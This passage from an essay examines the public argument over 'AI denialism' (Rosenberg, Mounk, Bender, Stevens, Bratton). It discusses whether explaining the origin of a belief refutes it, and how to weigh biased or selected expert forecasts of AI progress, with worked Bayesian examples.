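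OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans thinks the phrase lets the company avoid saying that it hasn't clearly found a product people want. He has a point, because a company can always blame its customers for not seeing how good its product is. Better access won't do much for people who have a capable model and still can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. But his complaint is about usefulness rather than capability. Evans also suggests that OpenAI wants advertising to pay for giving free users its latest and most expensive models, which would narrow the gap in access.

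When companies hold back a system for safety reasons, outsiders can't try it and have to rely on the developer's account. Few people trust AI companies, so advertising won't help convince the public. Independent testers such as METR are in a better position to do so, because far more people trust independent experts.

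## Does explaining why people hold a belief show that it is false?

Fear, distrust and using outdated chatbots can all lead people to doubt that AI will improve, and some writers present such explanations as if they answered the doubt. They call this doubt "denialism", a word that started a public argument in the winter of 2025–26.

### The argument over "denialism"

Louis Rosenberg is a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he writes that after GPT-5's mixed reviews, pundits declared that AI progress was slowing and that scaling had hit a wall. He thinks the public accepted this because people are in denial, the first stage of grief, about losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He calls the story of an AI bubble "a societal defense mechanism".

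Rosenberg does give some evidence that the pundits are wrong. He cites the improvement in Google's Gemini 3, and says AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier. He also cites a survey in which 85 percent of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025, but investment measures what companies hope for from AI, not what it can do.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes a related charge in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He describes three forms of denial and answers each before dismissing them as "cope". To those who say AI is incompetent, he replies that it now rivals all but the most gifted humans in most fields, though it still invents quotations. To those who call it a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, he replies that its abilities are real however it produces them, and that human thought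 may also rest on matching patterns. To those who say its economic effects are overblown, he replies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that firms and regulators are slow to adapt.

Mounk could be right on all three points without refuting the strict claim that AI can't improve. His opponents are talking about AI's present abilities, its understanding and its effects, and none of them has to believe that claim.

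Emily Bender's reply to Rosenberg, *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), is mainly about the harm that people do in building and using AI systems, and who gets to decide about it. It hardly discusses whether the systems are getting better. Bender says the "denialism" label is used to dismiss critics as frightened, ill-informed or wishful without answering them, and she complains that Rosenberg argues with "pundits" he never names. She also rejects the business professor Ethan Mollick's suggestion that critics try as hard as they can to make AI work, because she doesn't think it is her job to test companies' products for them. That is reasonable, but it means her essay offers no evidence about capability in either direction.

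In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens argues that Rosenberg conflates denialism, which means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, with denial, an ordinary way of coping with bad news. He says this lets Rosenberg treat disagreement as a symptom of denial. Stevens adds that most critics of AI aren't denying any established fact. But one of his examples of denialism is the statement "AI systems never improve", which is very close to the strict claim that AI can't become more capable than it is now.

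Before Rosenberg, Bratton had sorted people's reactions to AI into all five stages of grief in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, but he calls this a typology and "not a psychological diagnosis". He also grants that denial can be useful, since relentless criticism of early rule-based AI helped turn the field towards deep learning. Rosenberg makes the stronger claim that grief causes the doubt, which needs its own evidence.

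### "You say that because you are a man"

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis named one version of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver concludes that he will never need to refute anyone.

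Lewis asks us to suppose that he believes he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who wants to find out whether this is wishful thinking has to check his sums, because studying his psychology can't settle it. It becomes interesting to ask what made him so bad at arithmetic only if the sums are wrong.

Rosenberg and Mounk meet this standard better than their critics admit, because both argue that the doubters are wrong before explaining why they doubt. Rosenberg's argument was thin, but the 24-point rise in Epoch's index since GPT-5 supports his conclusion. His explanation for the doubt is weaker, because he offers no evidence that grief causes it, and the experiments on fear and belief provide little.

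Still, the origin of a belief sometimes does matter. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, is mainly concerned with moral beliefs, but he sets out a general form of argument:

1. Someone believes a claim because of some process X.
2. X is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth about that claim.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The argument works against a belief chosen by flipping a coin, and against a doting mother's admiration for a son she would admire whatever he did. It doesn't work against Einstein. He might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but he could still have based his beliefs about physics on evidence. For the same reason, Kahane rejects the idea that we could refute Karl Marx's views on alienation by showing that they came from a painful skin disease.

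The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen.

A rough test is whether the person would have held the belief even if it were false. Philosophers disagree about whether this test is exactly right, but it is good enough to show a problem with Rosenberg's account. He says that the public mood turned when GPT-5 got mixed reviews. If GPT-5 had astonished everyone, presumably fewer people would have decided that AI was stalling, even though they would have had more cause for grief. The doubters may have read far too much into one release, but they were responding to evidence.

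Even when the argument works, it shows only that a person has no good reason for the belief. The belief may still be true, just as someone who answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will get about half of them right.

### What is a biased forecast worth?

Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress is about to stall, and then a commentator predicts that it will. As with a company's announcement of a big advance, the prediction should raise your estimate only if the commentator was more likely to make it when it was true. Someone who predicts a stall with probability 0.9 either way leaves you at 20 percent. A better judge might predict a stall with probability 0.8 when one is coming and 0.2 when it isn't. Your estimate then becomes

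(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Most biased people are probably somewhere in between. The table also includes a commentator who leans towards predicting stalls but takes some notice of the facts.

| Commentator | Chance of predicting a stall if one is coming | Chance if none is coming | Your estimate if they predict a stall | Your estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
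| Says the same either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| Leans towards stalls | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Good judge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |

When a commentator is inclined to predict that AI progress will stall, that prediction is weak evidence of a stall. But if the same commentator says that no stall is coming, this is as strong as evidence from a good judge, because it goes against the commentator's inclination.

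If the good judge raised your confidence from 20 to 50 percent and you later learn that they would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, you should go back to 20 percent, but no lower. It also matters whether commentators think for themselves. A second good judge who reached the same view independently would raise your confidence from 50 to 80 percent, but one who got the view from reading the first would leave it at 50.

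In real life we don't know these probabilities, so we need some other reason to think a person is biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because fathers are rarely impartial, but not because you already know that Kirsten was better. If that were a good reason, you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you.

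Ballantyne adds that you would have to reconsider if the father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. Likewise, "he runs an AI company" is a fair start to a case against Rosenberg, but we should also ask whether anything offsets the bias, such as outsiders who check his claims.

### Do the optimists pass the same test?

People soon made that case. After C C (2025) posted excerpts from another of Rosenberg's essays on a web forum, in *The rise of AI denialism*, a user pointed out in reply what Rosenberg does for a living. Bender mentions it too. But almost everyone in this argument has something to gain from it. Bender's post ends with an advertisement for her book, and Mind Matters asks readers for support in light of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

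It is more useful to compare the forecasts of people with different amounts at stake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The panel is not sceptical about AI progress, since its median expert gives a 60 percent chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Financial interest could explain the gap, but the company heads have also seen unreleased models, so they may know more.

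In a second comparison of the panel's members, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy professionals and people who work in industry. If a salary from the industry strongly biased people, the last group's forecasts should have differed from the others. However, only 20 of that group's 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so this is weak evidence about the people with the most to gain.

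A company can end up employing mostly optimists even if nobody is biased. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers expect rapid progress. If half of those 300 join AI companies but only a tenth of the other 700 do, the companies employ 150 optimists and 70 others. About 68 percent of their staff then expect rapid progress, compared with 30 percent of the whole group, though nobody has changed their mind. Ballantyne compares this kind of problem to a trial, where a sensible juror may discount an honest expert witness because the juror knows that a lawyer picked the witnesses.

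There is some evidence that this happens in AI. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares predictions made since 2000 and finds that futurists and people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than everybody else. The groups' median dates span seventy years. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that collections of such predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades", though it relies on only 41 statements made since 2000, and they are old. More recently, experts have often predicted dates that were too late on questions with a clear answer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gives the example that in 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in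 2025.

A wider survey reduces the problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that their median estimate gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. According to the article, people working directly on AGI have been too optimistic, but they have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. A survey of AI researchers still leaves out people who never entered the field because they thought it was hopeless.

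The predictions we hear about are also a skewed sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will put it in their books, and the other five have no reason to mention it. Someone who collected predictions from these books would find only the five early ones.

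Some people may find a dramatic future appealing. Bratton suggests that talk of catastrophe attracts people in the AI industry because, if AI might end humanity, those in charge of it must be very important. That is plausible, but he has no more evidence for it than Rosenberg has for grief as an explanation.

Fluent text can mislead people as well. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People call this habit of reading understanding into fluent text the ELIZA effect, and one of Mounk's readers raises it against him. Weizenbaum's story is only an anecdote, but if the effect is strong, a good conversation is almost no evidence of understanding, because a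 fluent model will seem to understand whether or not it does. However, the effect can't raise a model's score on problems when a program checks the answers.

Other optimists just extend a trend line. Someone who does this every year will predict further gains whether or not a slowdown is near, just as the first commentator in the table always predicts the opposite. They will be right every year until the trend breaks, so a long run of correct forecasts doesn't show a worried investor that they can see a break coming.

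### An oxygen meter for opinions

We are bad at noticing our own biases. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see more bias in other people than in ourselves. We judge others by their behaviour but ourselves by introspection, and a biased opinion feels the same to us as an unbiased one. In one experiment, students thought the American president was more self-interested if they disagreed with his decision to invade Iraq. In a survey of college teachers, 94 percent rated their own work above average.

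Ballantyne compares us to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs her judgement without her feeling it, so she needs an oxygen meter, not another careful check of her fuel calculations. For opinions about AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a written forecast with a date and a number, because it can turn out wrong however reasonable it felt.

Readers can mostly judge claims about what AI can do now by the results, regardless of who makes them. A company's wish to impress investors won't make the proof checker Lean accept a faulty proof or raise a score on problems that outsiders keep secret, though it may affect which results the company publishes.

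We have less direct evidence about what AI will do in five years. We have the trends and some facts about chips, data and money, but somebody has to judge how to weigh them, and most of us need help from experts. If an enthusiast and a critic would each say the same thing whatever happened, a position halfway between them has no more evidence behind it than either of theirs. It makes more sense to listen to people whose forecasts have changed when the results did, and to pay particular attention when a critic admits that a new model is good or a company admits that its own is not.
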